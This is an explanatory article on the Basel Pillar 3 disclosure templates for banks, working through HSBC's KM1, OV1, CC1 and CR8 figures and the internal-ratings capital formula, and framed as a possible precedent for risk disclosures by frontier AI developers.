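# Pillar 3 disclosure templates for banks, and whether a similar format could work for frontier AI developers

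## Why banks publish their risk and capital figures

Pillar 3 is the part of the Basel framework, the international rulebook for banks, under which banks publish figures on their risks and on the capital that would absorb their losses. Banks enter most of these figures in templates, which are forms with content set by the rulebook, so that outsiders can compare banks. Regulators call the aim market discipline, meaning that investors, creditors and customers who can see a bank's risks will charge it more or take their money elsewhere when those risks grow too large. Companies that train the most capable AI models also publish documents on the risks of those models, and the bank templates are a precedent for standardizing those documents.

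The Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), the standard now in force, applies to internationally active banks. Each bank reports for its whole group and publishes its Pillar 3 report at the same time as its financial report.

### The Basel Committee and the three pillars

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international standards for banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt had disrupted currency and banking markets. According to the committee's own history, it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. It is named after Basel, where it has its headquarters at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

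The Basel Committee's standards bind no one until a jurisdiction adopts them. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into their own law and may set stricter rules. Adoption can be slow. According to the BIS press release *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (March 2026), about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented, or were about to implement, the outstanding parts of Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09.

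The Committee's first capital standard, the 1988 Accord, centred on a single requirement, that banks hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Its successor, Basel II, published in June 2004, had three pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital by formula. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of an individual bank, which can pick up risks the formulas miss. Pillar 3 is public disclosure.

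Basel II gave banks more freedom to calculate their own capital requirements. Pillar 3 disclosures were meant to make the results easier for outsiders to assess, as Calver and Owladi (2017) explain in *Pillar 3 disclosures*, written for the Bank of England. They also distinguish these disclosures from audited accounts and regulatory returns. Audited accounts are public but lack the information readers need to judge or compare capital adequacy. Regulatory returns contain far more detail, but banks generally send them to the supervisor in private.

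### Capital and the capital ratio

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with money it must repay to depositors and lenders, and partly with capital. The highest-quality capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of shareholders' money and past profits. A bank can increase its CET1 by keeping profits instead of paying them out, or by selling new shares, according to the Bank of England's public explainer *What is capital?*

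When borrowers default, the bank's assets shrink but its debts do not, so the loss reduces its capital. If losses exceed capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) explains that capital is a source of funding and that the money has already gone into the bank's assets. It warns against the common description of banks as "holding" capital or setting it aside, as though it were cash in a vault.

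How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns, since a government bond is less likely to go bad than a loan to a small company. The rules therefore multiply each exposure by a risk weight and add up the results. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the CET1 ratio is:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ RWA

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded with $94 billion of deposits and debt and $6 billion of CET1 capital. The weights below are illustrative.

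| Exposure | Amount ($bn) | Risk weight | RWA ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The CET1 ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. The Basel capital rules on the BIS website set a minimum of 4.5% plus a buffer of 2.5%, so the bank is above the combined 7%. (Wider measures of capital, which also count some instruments other than common equity, have minimums of 6% and 8%.) If $2 billion of the company loans become worthless, capital falls to $4 billion and RWA to $58 billion, and the ratio drops to 6.9%. The bank is still solvent and above the minimum, but it is using part of its buffer, so the rules restrict what it may pay out to shareholders. A $6 billion loss would have wiped out its capital. The Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* gives a CET1 ratio of about 11% as the appropriate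 benchmark for capital requirements across the UK banking system.

Under the standardised approaches, a bank takes its risk weights from the rulebook. With its supervisor's permission, it may instead calculate its RWA using an internal model, its own statistical estimate of risk. If such a model assigned a 25% risk weight to the mortgages above, RWA before the loss would be $50 billion instead of $60 billion, and the CET1 ratio would be 12% instead of 10%, with the same loans and capital.

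An outsider who sees only the 12% capital ratio cannot tell whether the bank has safer mortgages or a more lenient model, which is a good reason to publish the ratio's inputs as well. The Basel Committee acknowledges that a wide range of stakeholders lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the peak of the financial crisis. The Committee's own analyses found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets (RWA).

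### The chain of market discipline

In theory, Pillar 3 makes banks safer in four steps. A bank discloses its risks, outsiders understand the disclosure, they change the price or amount of the funding they provide, and the bank's managers respond by running the bank more safely. If any step fails, publication does not make the bank safer.

Bliss and Flannery (2000), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring is the hypothesis that investors accurately understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its shares and bonds. Influence is the process by which a change in those prices leads managers to counteract a deterioration. The distinction matters for policy because investors can monitor a bank well without influencing its managers. If a bank's bond price falls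 on bad news, supervisors and anyone else watching can learn from it, but the fall disciplines the bank only if its managers act on it.

Each link in the chain depends on its own condition. In his 2001 speech *Market discipline and financial stability*, Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, named four requirements for market discipline: enough information, the ability to process it, the right incentives, and mechanisms for exercising discipline. These match the links fairly well, though managers' own incentives need more attention than he gave them.

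Disclosure has to be sufficient, reliable and comparable, especially when the news is bad. Banks have some reason to volunteer information, since investors who know more may lend more cheaply. But Crockett thought that markets persistently supply too little of it, because whoever produces the information bears the cost while everyone benefits, and because conflicts of interest between those who supply funds and those who use them get worse in bad times. Calver and Owladi add a co-ordination problem, which is that even a candid bank cannot make its figures comparable unless other banks use the same definitions. These problems are the economic case for requiring banks to disclose in a standard form.

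Calver and Owladi's main illustration is the financial crisis. They say that in the years before it, investors funded sound and unsound banks on similar terms because they could not tell them apart. When investors lost confidence, they still could not tell which banks were sound, and funding costs rose even for healthier ones. This is good evidence that opacity does harm both when investors are confident and when they are not. It is weaker evidence that investors would have acted on better figures, which depends on the remaining links.

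Understanding a bank's disclosures takes skill and time. For investors to do this work, Bliss and Flannery note, the private benefits of monitoring must outweigh its costs. An investor with a small holding may reasonably leave the reading to others, but if every investor does so, nobody reads the disclosures. Calver and Owladi distinguish disclosure, the act of providing information, from transparency, which arises only if the information is reliable and the market can interpret and use it. More disclosure may therefore reduce transparency if it consists of many figures that readers can't understand.

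Crockett observed that markets are reasonably good at judging the relative risk of different borrowers at a given moment, but much worse at judging the risk of the whole system over time. Indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when, with hindsight, risk was greatest. A format for comparing banks can therefore help a reader find the weakest bank in a group, but it is a poor defence against an error that all the banks and their investors share, however carefully the disclosures are read.

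Outsiders who understand the figures also need a reason to act on them, so creditors must expect to bear losses if the bank fails. Suppose the bank in the example has to replace $20 billion of maturing bonds. If investors demand one percentage point more in interest, the bank pays an extra $200 million a year. If they refuse to lend, it must find $20 billion elsewhere or sell assets. But a bondholder who expects the government to rescue the bank has little reason to demand the extra point, and a fully insured depositor has none. The economist Martin Hellwig traces the Committee's recommendations on market discipline partly to this explanation of the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which held that deposit insurance had removed every incentive for depositors to monitor the institutions that held their savings.

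Since the financial crisis, regulators have tried to put creditors' money back at risk through bail-in, which makes creditors of a failing bank take losses before taxpayers do. Calver and Owladi describe bail-in capital and credible plans for winding up a failing bank as ways to give creditors a stronger interest in the disclosures. Bail-in works only to the extent that creditors believe a government would go through with it.

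Timing is another difficulty. Crockett warned that a bank's funding costs may not rise early enough to stop a dangerous build-up of risk, and that when investors do withdraw, they may all do so together, as in a bank run. Some disclosures could trigger such a withdrawal. Calver and Owladi give the example of emergency borrowing from the central bank, where early publication could undermine the confidence the loan was meant to protect. So the theory does not support publishing everything immediately.

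The last link, influence, works only if managers care what investors think and the investors they care about want less risk. Bondholders get a fixed return at best, so they want the bank to avoid default. Shareholders keep the gains above that and may welcome more risk if the expected return is high enough. Managers whose pay follows the share price may therefore respond to the market by taking risks that bondholders oppose.

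Bliss and Flannery measured how often the two groups disagree. They matched the accounts of 107 US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to share and bond prices from 1986 onwards, which gave 2,490 observations, each covering one firm in one quarter. Shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in 35% of these, and in 45% after adjusting for general movements in the share and bond markets. They then looked for signs that managers changed course after investors pushed the prices up or down, using several measures of the market's signal, many measures of managers' actions, and various delays between the two. They found weak and mixed evidence that investors influenced managers.

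Bliss and Flannery did not doubt that investors can force a company to act in an extreme case. Penn Central, an American railway company, had to file for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. But regulators who appeal to market discipline hope for gentler, routine pressure that corrects a bank long before it fails, and Bliss and Flannery found no strong evidence of that. Their data predate both Pillar 3 and bail-in, so the study does not test the templates. They thought there was plenty of evidence that prices respond to news about banks, but their findings mean it cannot be treated as evidence that managers respond to prices.

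### From Basel II to the present standard

The theory has changed little since 2001. The form of the disclosures has changed a good deal.

- June 2004: the Committee publishes Basel II, with disclosure as its third pillar but without templates. Banks may present the information as they choose, which, in the judgement of Calver and Owladi, makes them harder to compare and makes it easier for them to obfuscate.
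- July 2009: in response to the crisis the Committee adds requirements in six areas, with the main focus on securitisations, which are pools of loans repackaged as tradable securities.
- January 2015: the first phase of a thorough revision introduces common templates, with a fixed format for the figures that matter most to the analysis of a bank's capital requirements.
- March 2017: with the Basel Committee's *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2017), the second phase, the Committee brings all its existing disclosure rules into Pillar 3, including those on liquidity and pay, and adds a "dashboard" of key figures.
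- December 2018: the Committee issues an updated framework, the Basel Committee's *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2018). The contents of the enhanced framework, as the BIS's *Pillar 3 framework* (2019) sets them out, include a comparison of modelled with standardised RWA.
- Now: these requirements form one standard within the consolidated Basel Framework. Its opening chapter has been in force in its present version since 1 January 2026, and the standard has newer chapters on exposures to governments and to cryptoassets. The Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025), a consultation paper, counts 82 templates, 67 of them wholly or partly for figures, and contains a proposal that banks or their supervisors publish most of those figures in a form that software can read directly.

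## How the templates are built

Under Basel II, each bank designed its own Pillar 3 report, and readers found the reports hard to use. Calver and Owladi write that after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee concluded that its disclosure rules had failed. The rules had not revealed banks' material risks or given investors figures comparable enough to judge whether a bank had sufficient capital or how it stood against its peers.

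### Complaints about free-form reports

In 2012 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, announced an Enhanced Disclosure Task Force to work on the problem. Its members included both writers and users of bank reports, drawn from global banks, audit firms, asset managers, credit rating agencies, investors and analysts. In its first report, the Task Force complained that banks published a large volume of disjointed disclosures, which made it hard for readers to find what they needed or understand a bank's overall risks. Vague, complex or legalistic wording added to the difficulty.

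The Task Force published seven principles and 32 recommendations, covering banks' internal and accounting measures of risk as well as the regulatory ones. Banks reported following more of the recommendations each year, but a 2015 review by a group of users within the Task Force found that they had implemented less than they claimed, particularly on credit risk. A bank can sincerely believe it has followed a general recommendation when readers cannot find the information, but that mistake is harder to make when a form has a numbered cell for it.

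The Basel Committee's January 2015 revision introduced fixed templates for the most important figures and kept flexible formats for useful but less central information. For credit risk, Basel II had five flexible tables. The revised standard also had five, plus ten fixed templates. The major UK banks first used the new templates in their end-2016 reports.

Standard forms did not make the reports short. Calver and Owladi found that the Pillar 3 reports of the six largest UK banks and building societies had lengthened steadily since 2008. The lengths also differed widely from bank to bank, which they took as a sign that banks still presented information in different ways. (The comparison is rough, because a bank may place some of its disclosures in other documents.)

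### The general rules

Chapter DIS10 of the disclosure standard contains the rules common to all the templates. The Basel Committee applies them to a whole banking group, so a parent company reports for itself and its subsidiaries as though they were one bank.

A bank must publish its Pillar 3 report as a standalone document. It may attach the report to its annual report, or include it as a separate section, if readers can easily identify it. The bank or its supervisor must keep an online archive of past reports. UBS, for example, still lists its report for the end of 2018.

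Some templates are due every quarter, some every half-year and some once a year. A bank normally publishes them with its accounts. If it publishes no accounts for a particular quarter, it must publish the templates within the time it normally takes to publish its regular accounts. A bank that publishes its annual accounts five weeks after the year-end therefore has five weeks for its quarterly templates too. HSBC's latest half-year accounts, *2026 Interim results* (2026), are dated 4 August, five weeks after the period ended on 30 June.

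Banks may "signpost" some disclosures, which means publishing them in another document and telling readers where to look. The signpost must give the disclosure's title and number, the other document's name, the page and paragraph, and a web link if there is one. Banks can signpost any flexible template. They can signpost a fixed template only if the other document is mandatory, covers the same group of companies and presents equivalent information in an equivalent form, and if the law limits the supervisor's power to demand the same information twice. In either case, the bank must have checked the data at least as thoroughly as the rest of its Pillar 3 report.

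A bank must apply at least the same internal review and controls to its Pillar 3 figures as to the management discussion in its financial report, and its board must approve a formal disclosure policy that describes those controls. At least one senior officer, ideally a board member, must attest in writing that the bank prepared the disclosures in accordance with the controls. This attestation covers the process rather than each number. HSBC's main Hong Kong subsidiary explains in *於2026年6月30日的第三支柱資料披露* (2026), the Chinese edition of its Pillar 3 report, that the disclosures need no external audit but that the group's internal auditors reviewed them independently.

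DIS10 also sets five guiding principles: disclosures should be clear, comprehensive, meaningful to users, consistent over time and comparable across banks. These resemble the Task Force's principles, and they can conflict. The Basel Committee says comprehensive disclosures need enough flexibility to reflect how a bank's own managers assess risk, but comparability requires banks to present the same things in the same way. Two banks whose managers assess risk differently cannot fully satisfy both principles with one form, so the Committee compromises by making some formats fixed and others flexible.

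The last general rule allows a bank to withhold an item in exceptional cases, when publishing it might reveal the bank's position or breach its legal obligations by making proprietary or confidential information public. The bank must still publish more general information on the same subject. It must also state in its commentary that it has withheld the item, and explain why.

Under a separate rule, a bank may leave out information it considers meaningless to users, usually because the amounts are too small to matter. It must explain its judgement, describe the portfolios concerned and give their total RWA. If a report complies with both rules, a reader can tell whether information was left out deliberately or by mistake.

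### The parts of a template

Every template opens with the same headings. In KM1, the template for key metrics, they read as follows.

| Part | What it contains in KM1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To give an overview of the bank's regulatory metrics |
| Scope of application | Mandatory for all banks |
| Content | Capital, leverage and liquidity ratios at the end of the quarter and of the four quarters before it |
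| Frequency | Quarterly |
| Format | Fixed |
| Accompanying narrative | An explanation of any significant change and what drove it |

The grid below these headings has numbered rows and lettered columns, so every cell has an address. KM1:5/a, for instance, is the latest CET1 ratio. Definitions of individual rows follow the grid, and many templates then list cells that must equal cells in other templates.

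KM2 is mandatory only for the largest banks, those that regulators class as globally systemically important, and CR8 only for banks that use internal models for credit risk. Each bank chooses the form of its narrative.

Row definitions are in the small print, but they can change the figure a bank reports. One row of KM1 holds a bank's stock of high-quality liquid assets, meaning cash and securities that it could quickly turn into cash. The Basel definition calls for the average of daily figures over the previous quarter. HSBC, which follows the UK version of the rules, bases its liquidity coverage ratio on an average of the preceding 12 months. The row has the same number and nearly the same name in both versions, but a bank that lost a great deal of liquidity in the latest quarter would show a smaller fall on HSBC's basis than on the Basel one.

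In December 2025, the Basel Committee counted 82 templates in the standard. Fifteen of them, including the one on pay policy, are for qualitative information only. Another seven have no prescribed layout for their figures, so the Committee's proposal for machine-readable data definitely covers only the remaining 60.

In the template codes, KM stands for key metrics, OV for overview, CC for composition of capital and CR for credit risk. A code that ends in a letter, such as OVA, usually refers to a "table", the standard's term for a form used mainly for qualitative information.

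### HSBC's key metrics: template KM1

HSBC's *Pillar 3 Disclosures at 30 June 2026* (2026) contains 54 numbered tables, most of them UK versions of Basel templates. KM1 comes first, and the excerpt below shows some of its rows for four of the five quarters.

| Row | Metric | 30 Jun 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CET1 capital ($bn) | 129.8 | 132.6 | 124.0 | 127.7 |
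| 4 | Total RWA ($bn) | 886.9 | 888.6 | 883.8 | 906.4 |
| 5 | CET1 ratio (%) | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| 12 | CET1 left after minimum requirements (% of RWA) | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 13 | Leverage exposure ($bn) | 2,792.9 | 2,877.1 | 2,947.0 | 3,076.2 |
| 14 | Leverage ratio (%) | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 17 | Liquidity coverage ratio (%) | 140 | 137 | 135 | 134 |
| 20 | Net stable funding ratio (%) | 145 | 143 | 142 | 140 |

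The headline is the CET1 ratio of 14.1%. That looks like more than three times the Basel minimum of 4.5%, but the minimum is a poor guide to how much room HSBC has. Its supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires a further 1.4% of RWA in CET1, and row 12 shows what remains after both, namely 8.2%. Out of that, HSBC must also meet buffers of 5.2%. Template CC1 gives the full CET1 requirement as 11.2% after rounding. The true margin is therefore about 2.9 percentage points, or some $26 billion. (Another part of the supervisor's requirements, known as Pillar 2B, lies outside these figures.)

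The leverage ratio is a cruder measure. It divides tier 1 capital (CET1 plus certain other loss-absorbing instruments) by the bank's total exposures without risk weights, so the bank's internal estimates of those weights cannot improve the ratio. HSBC excludes its claims on central banks from total exposures, as UK rules provide.

The two liquidity ratios cover a different risk, that a bank runs out of cash while still solvent. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with its net cash outflow in a 30-day crisis. The net stable funding ratio compares its stable funding with the amount its assets require.

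All four ratios fell over the year to June 2026, and none was near its minimum. Leverage exposure grew by 10%, but RWA grew by only 2%. Dividing RWA by leverage exposure gives a rough average risk weight, which fell from 31.8% to 29.5%. HSBC may have added mostly low-risk assets or assigned lower weights to the assets it already had, but KM1 alone doesn't have enough detail to tell.

### RWA by type of risk: template OV1

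OV1 breaks down the denominator of the capital ratio. Four of the five rows within credit risk appear separately below.

| Row | Type of risk | RWA, 31 Mar 2026 ($m) | RWA, 30 Jun 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit risk | 677,725 | 696,178 |
| 2 | – standardised approach | 197,483 | 202,904 |
| 3 | – foundation internal ratings | 85,644 | 90,990 |
| 4 | – slotting approach | 20,999 | 20,787 |
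| 5 | – advanced internal ratings | 368,650 | 376,603 |
| 6 | Counterparty credit risk | 42,917 | 48,179 |
| 15 | Settlement risk | 153 | 71 |
| 16 | Securitisations | 11,322 | 11,748 |
| 20 | Market risk | 32,085 | 30,631 |
| UK-23b | Operational risk | 119,557 | 119,610 |
| 29 | Total | 883,759 | 906,417 |

Credit risk, the danger that borrowers default, makes up 77% of the total. Counterparty credit risk is the same danger in derivatives and similar contracts. Operational risk, which covers losses from failures such as fraud or faulty systems, contributes another 13%. Market risk, the risk of losses when prices move, contributes just over 3%, so HSBC's trading accounts for only a small part of its capital requirement.

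The indented rows show who estimated the risk. Under the foundation approach, the bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the rules set most of the other inputs. Under the advanced approach, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The two approaches together produce $467.6 billion of RWA, about two-thirds of the credit total. With the internal models for market and counterparty risk included, HSBC's own models produce more than half of the denominator of its headline ratio. A bank with no internal models could report the same 14.1% but would have calculated it very differently.

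The Basel version of OV1 has three more rows for the output floor, the rule that total RWA may not fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standardised approaches. HSBC's version lacks these rows because the UK will not introduce that part of Basel III until January 2027.

### What counts as capital: template CC1

CC1 breaks down a bank's regulatory capital, the numerator of its capital ratio, much as OV1 breaks down the risk-weighted assets in the denominator. It starts with the money that shareholders have put into the bank or left in it, then deducts assets that might be worth little in a crisis.

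| Row | Item at 30 June 2026 | $m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary shares and share premium | 8,837 |
| 2 | Retained earnings | 154,385 |
| 3 | Other reserves | −2,378 |
| 5 | Minority interests | 41 |
| UK-5a | Interim profit after expected dividends | 7,073 |
| 6 | CET1 before adjustments | 167,958 |
| 8 | Goodwill and other intangible assets | −13,377 |
| 15 | Surplus in pension funds | −6,271 |
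| 19 | Large holdings in other financial firms, above a threshold | −15,593 |
| | Seven smaller adjustments, net | −5,025 |
| 29 | CET1 capital | 127,692 |

The deductions remove assets that a failing bank might not be able to use to cover its losses. Goodwill is what HSBC paid for businesses above the value of their identifiable assets, and nobody would buy it separately. A pension surplus belongs to the pension fund, and the bank may not be able to withdraw it. A stake in an insurer may lose its value in the same crisis that hits the bank, and the insurer needs that capital for its own losses.

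HSBC's published balance sheet shows equity of $197.1 billion, but less than two-thirds of this counts as Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital. Regulatory adjustments account for much of the difference. Most of the rest is $23.7 billion of instruments that accountants treat as equity but regulators place in a lower tier of capital.

CC1 also helps explain why the CET1 ratio fell from 14.9% in December to 14.1% in June. Minority interests, the capital that belongs to outside shareholders in HSBC's subsidiaries, fell from $3.3 billion to $41 million after HSBC bought out the other shareholders of Hang Seng Bank, its Hong Kong subsidiary, in January. HSBC says in its narrative that its strategic transactions, mainly this one, lowered the ratio by 1.1 percentage points. Profits added 1.9 points, while dividends subtracted 1.0 and higher RWA 0.5. None of this suggests that HSBC's loans had gone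 bad, which a reader who saw only the headline ratio might have feared.

### What moved the RWA: template CR8

CR8 is a flow statement. It starts with the credit RWA from internal ratings at the end of the previous quarter, breaks down the change since then by a set list of causes, and ends with the new total. HSBC publishes four quarters side by side and adds them up in the last column.

| Row | Cause of change | Second quarter 2026 ($m) | Year to June 2026 ($m) |
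|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RWA at start | 461,900 | 477,551 |
| 2 | Asset size | +14,603 | +27,275 |
| 3 | Asset quality | +3,883 | −3,086 |
| 4 | Model updates | +393 | −1,472 |
| 5 | Methodology and policy | −5,171 | −19,412 |
| 6 | Acquisitions and disposals | 0 | −871 |
| 7 | Foreign exchange movements | −152 | −4,529 |
| 9 | RWA at end | 475,456 | 475,456 |

The total fell by only $2.1 billion over the year. But growth in lending and other assets added $27.3 billion, and changes in methodology and policy removed $19.4 billion, more than half of it in the last quarter of 2025.

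Without the $19.4 billion reduction from methodology changes, HSBC's total RWA in June would have been about $925.8 billion and its CET1 ratio about 13.8%, all else being equal. HSBC's target range is 14% to 14.5%, so it would have missed the range without those changes. But HSBC might have responded to a lower ratio by paying out less to its shareholders or making fewer loans. The methodology changes also account for about a quarter of the fall in the average risk weight, which KM1 does not explain. The rest must have other causes, such as growth in low-risk assets.

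CR8 does not show whether the new weights are better. A change of method can correct an estimate that was too cautious or make a sound one too lenient, and both appear as negative numbers in row 5. The narrative does little to distinguish them. The Basel Committee defines the row as the effect of changes driven by regulatory policy, but HSBC attributes the latest reduction to "credit risk parameter refinements", mainly in its corporate and institutional bank, without making clear whether a regulator prompted them. The bank also estimates how much of the change is due to each cause, and the standard requires only that this estimate be reasonable.

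Even so, an analyst can use CR8 to ask the bank what changed in the last quarter of 2025 to remove $10.5 billion of RWA. An analyst who saw only the ratio rise from 14.5% to 14.9% that quarter could not have known to ask this.

### Checking one template against another

The Committee calls the matching cells "linkages", and for KM1 alone it lists 23 of them. HSBC's CET1 capital of $127.7 billion in row 1 of KM1 must equal row 29 of CC1, which is $127,692 million. Its total RWA must be the same in row 4 of KM1, row 60 of CC1 and row 29 of OV1, and all three agree on $906,417 million, allowing for KM1's rounding. A reader can then divide the one by the other:

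127,692 ÷ 906,417 = 14.09%

This rounds to the published 14.1%. The rows of OV1 add up to its total, and each quarter's opening figure in CR8 is the previous quarter's closing figure.

Readers can also use template CC2 to check the Pillar 3 figures against the bank's accounts. The template shows the published balance sheet beside a regulatory version, which treats insurance subsidiaries differently, and marks the lines that feed into capital with letters that also appear in CC1. In HSBC's balance sheet, the lines marked "a" are share capital of $8,592 million and share premium of $245 million, which add up to the $8,837 million in row 1 of CC1. Amounts with the same letter do not always match exactly, because the capital rules may count only part of a balance-sheet item. For example, the pension assets marked "j" are $8,362 million in CC2, but the deduction in CC1 is $6,271 million.

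OV1 and CR8 are harder to reconcile. The foundation, slotting and advanced rows of OV1 add up to $488.4 billion, which is $12.9 billion more than the closing figure in CR8. The gap in March was similar, at $13.4 billion. HSBC notes that its CR8 excludes, among other things, assets that are not credit obligations. That probably explains the gap, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the two templates because neither itemises the difference. The standard refers readers to CR6 for an exact match, but CR6 is a much longer template that sorts modelled loans by their probability of default.

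All these checks test consistency. They can expose a copying error, a figure from the wrong date or two departments using different definitions, but not a bad estimate. If HSBC's models understated the risk of its corporate loans, the understated figure would pass from CR6 into OV1, CC1 and KM1, and every linkage would still hold. HSBC warns that it is still strengthening its regulatory reporting, and that the work may affect some of its ratios.

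### Fixed and flexible formats

Banks can make limited changes to a fixed-format template. A bank may delete a row that does not apply to it or whose contents would not be meaningful, but it may not renumber the remaining rows. HSBC's CR8, for example, omits row 8, which is reserved for "other" causes, and goes from row 7 to row 9. A bank may also add sub-rows for extra detail. In CR8, it may not alter the opening and closing rows, and it must insert any additional causes between rows 7 and 8. In KM1, a bank may add its own metrics if it defines them and explains how they are calculated, but they may not replace the prescribed ones, so it cannot swap an unflattering ratio for a more attractive one.

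Row numbers let a reader or a program find the same item in many reports, as long as regulators keep the numbers the same. In the Basel version of OV1, row 24 is operational risk. In HSBC's UK version, row 24 is a group of assets with a 250% risk weight, and operational risk is in row UK-23b. Anyone who collected row 24 from both kinds of report would be comparing HSBC's $45.9 billion for those assets with other banks' figures for operational risk.

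A flexible format gives a bank more freedom, but the bank must still provide a similar level of detail. One example is CR10, which covers specialised lending, meaning loans repaid from the income of a project or asset such as a power station or an office building. Under the slotting approach, the bank sorts these loans into five categories from "strong" to "default", most of which carry set risk weights. The Basel Committee describes the breakdown in CR10 as indicative because banks take the data from their domestic rules. With a fixed grid, some banks would have to recalculate their figures for a category that their own supervisor does not use.

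The case for flexibility is even stronger for qualitative information. In Table OVA, a bank describes its approach to risk under seven headings, including how its business model shapes its risks, who is responsible for them and how it uses stress tests. A lender to local farmers and a global derivatives dealer would have little in common to enter in a grid, and both would probably tick the same boxes on a checklist. The drawback is that readers have to work through each bank's prose and judge whether a difference in wording reflects a difference in practice.

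Some templates combine fixed and flexible elements. In CR7, which shows how credit derivatives affect RWA, the Committee fixes the columns but lets each jurisdiction set the rows to match its own loan categories. Table CCA, which describes a bank's capital instruments, is officially flexible but lists numbered features down to row 37, many with a fixed set of answers. For instance, a bank must state whether payments on an instrument are fully discretionary, partially discretionary or mandatory. Qualitative facts can therefore go into a standard form when there are only a few possible answers and everyone agrees what they mean.

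The Committee's choice to allow flexibility is most debatable for figures that readers particularly want to compare. For example, banks may choose their own layout for CR9, which shows the default rates their models predicted beside the actual rates.

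## Why identical templates can hold figures that are not comparable

Two banks can fill in the same row of a template as instructed and still report figures that mean different things, because each uses its own model. This matters most in credit risk. The rulebook fixes the formula that turns a bank's internal ratings into risk-weighted assets (RWA), so the banks' disagreements come from the inputs.

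### The internal ratings formula

The formula for loans to companies, banks and governments has four inputs.

- Probability of default (PD) is the average percentage of borrowers in a rating grade that default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including credit lines it is likely to draw before then.
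- Maturity (M) is the effective remaining life of the loan, in years.

*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) gives the reasoning. In an average year, a bank expects to lose the probability of default (PD) × loss given default (LGD) × exposure at default (EAD) on a loan, and it covers this loss through the interest it charges and its provisions. Capital is for the years in which losses are much higher. The Committee chose a confidence level of 99.9%, so in theory credit losses should exceed a bank's provisions and capital only once in a thousand years.

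The formula therefore needs the default rate in a terrible year, while banks estimate the rate in an average one. To get from one to the other, the Committee used a model in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the company's own luck and partly on a single factor that affects all borrowers, roughly the state of the economy. In a large portfolio of small loans, the good and bad luck of individual borrowers cancels out and only the common factor matters. The capital requirement K, per euro of exposure, is:

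K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse. The term that begins with N is the default rate in the terrible year. Subtracting PD removes the expected loss, which provisions should already cover. The last part raises the requirement for loans with more than a year to run, since their borrowers have more time to deteriorate. The multiplier of 12.5 is 1 ÷ 8%, so 8% of RWA equals K × EAD.

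Banks do not estimate R or b. Basel II calculates both from PD:

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

R measures how strongly borrowers' financial health moves together. It falls from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest, whose problems are more often specific to them.

The Committee wanted the capital requirement for a loan to depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank owned, because it thought the alternatives would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. It therefore calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left concentration to be addressed under Pillar 2. As a result, a bank that lends to fifty industries and a bank that lends to one can report the same RWA, even though the second is riskier.

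### Two banks with the same loans

Suppose that Bank A and Bank B hold identical €1 billion portfolios of corporate loans, and each has €80 million of capital against them. Both assume a 45% loss given default (LGD) and a maturity of 2.5 years. Bank A estimates that 0.5% of the borrowers will default in an average year, and Bank B estimates 1%.

| Step | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in an average year (PD) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
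| Correlation (R) | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Loss in that year, at 45% LGD | 4.40% | 6.31% |
| Loss in that year less expected loss | 4.17% | 5.86% |
| Maturity factor | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| Capital requirement (K) | 5.57% | 7.39% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| RWA | €696m | €923m |
| Capital ratio on €80m | 11.5% | 8.7% |

*Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of the Basel II annex, gives matching risk weights of 69.61% and 92.32%. The annex leaves out the 6% that Basel II added to modelled credit RWA. Bank A's capital ratio is 2.8 percentage points higher than Bank B's, although their loans and capital are the same. Both would enter their ratio in the same row of KM1.

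Whether the annual probability of default is 0.5% or 1% is hard to settle with evidence. With 1,000 borrowers, Bank A expects five defaults a year and Bank B expects ten, but the actual number varies with the economy.

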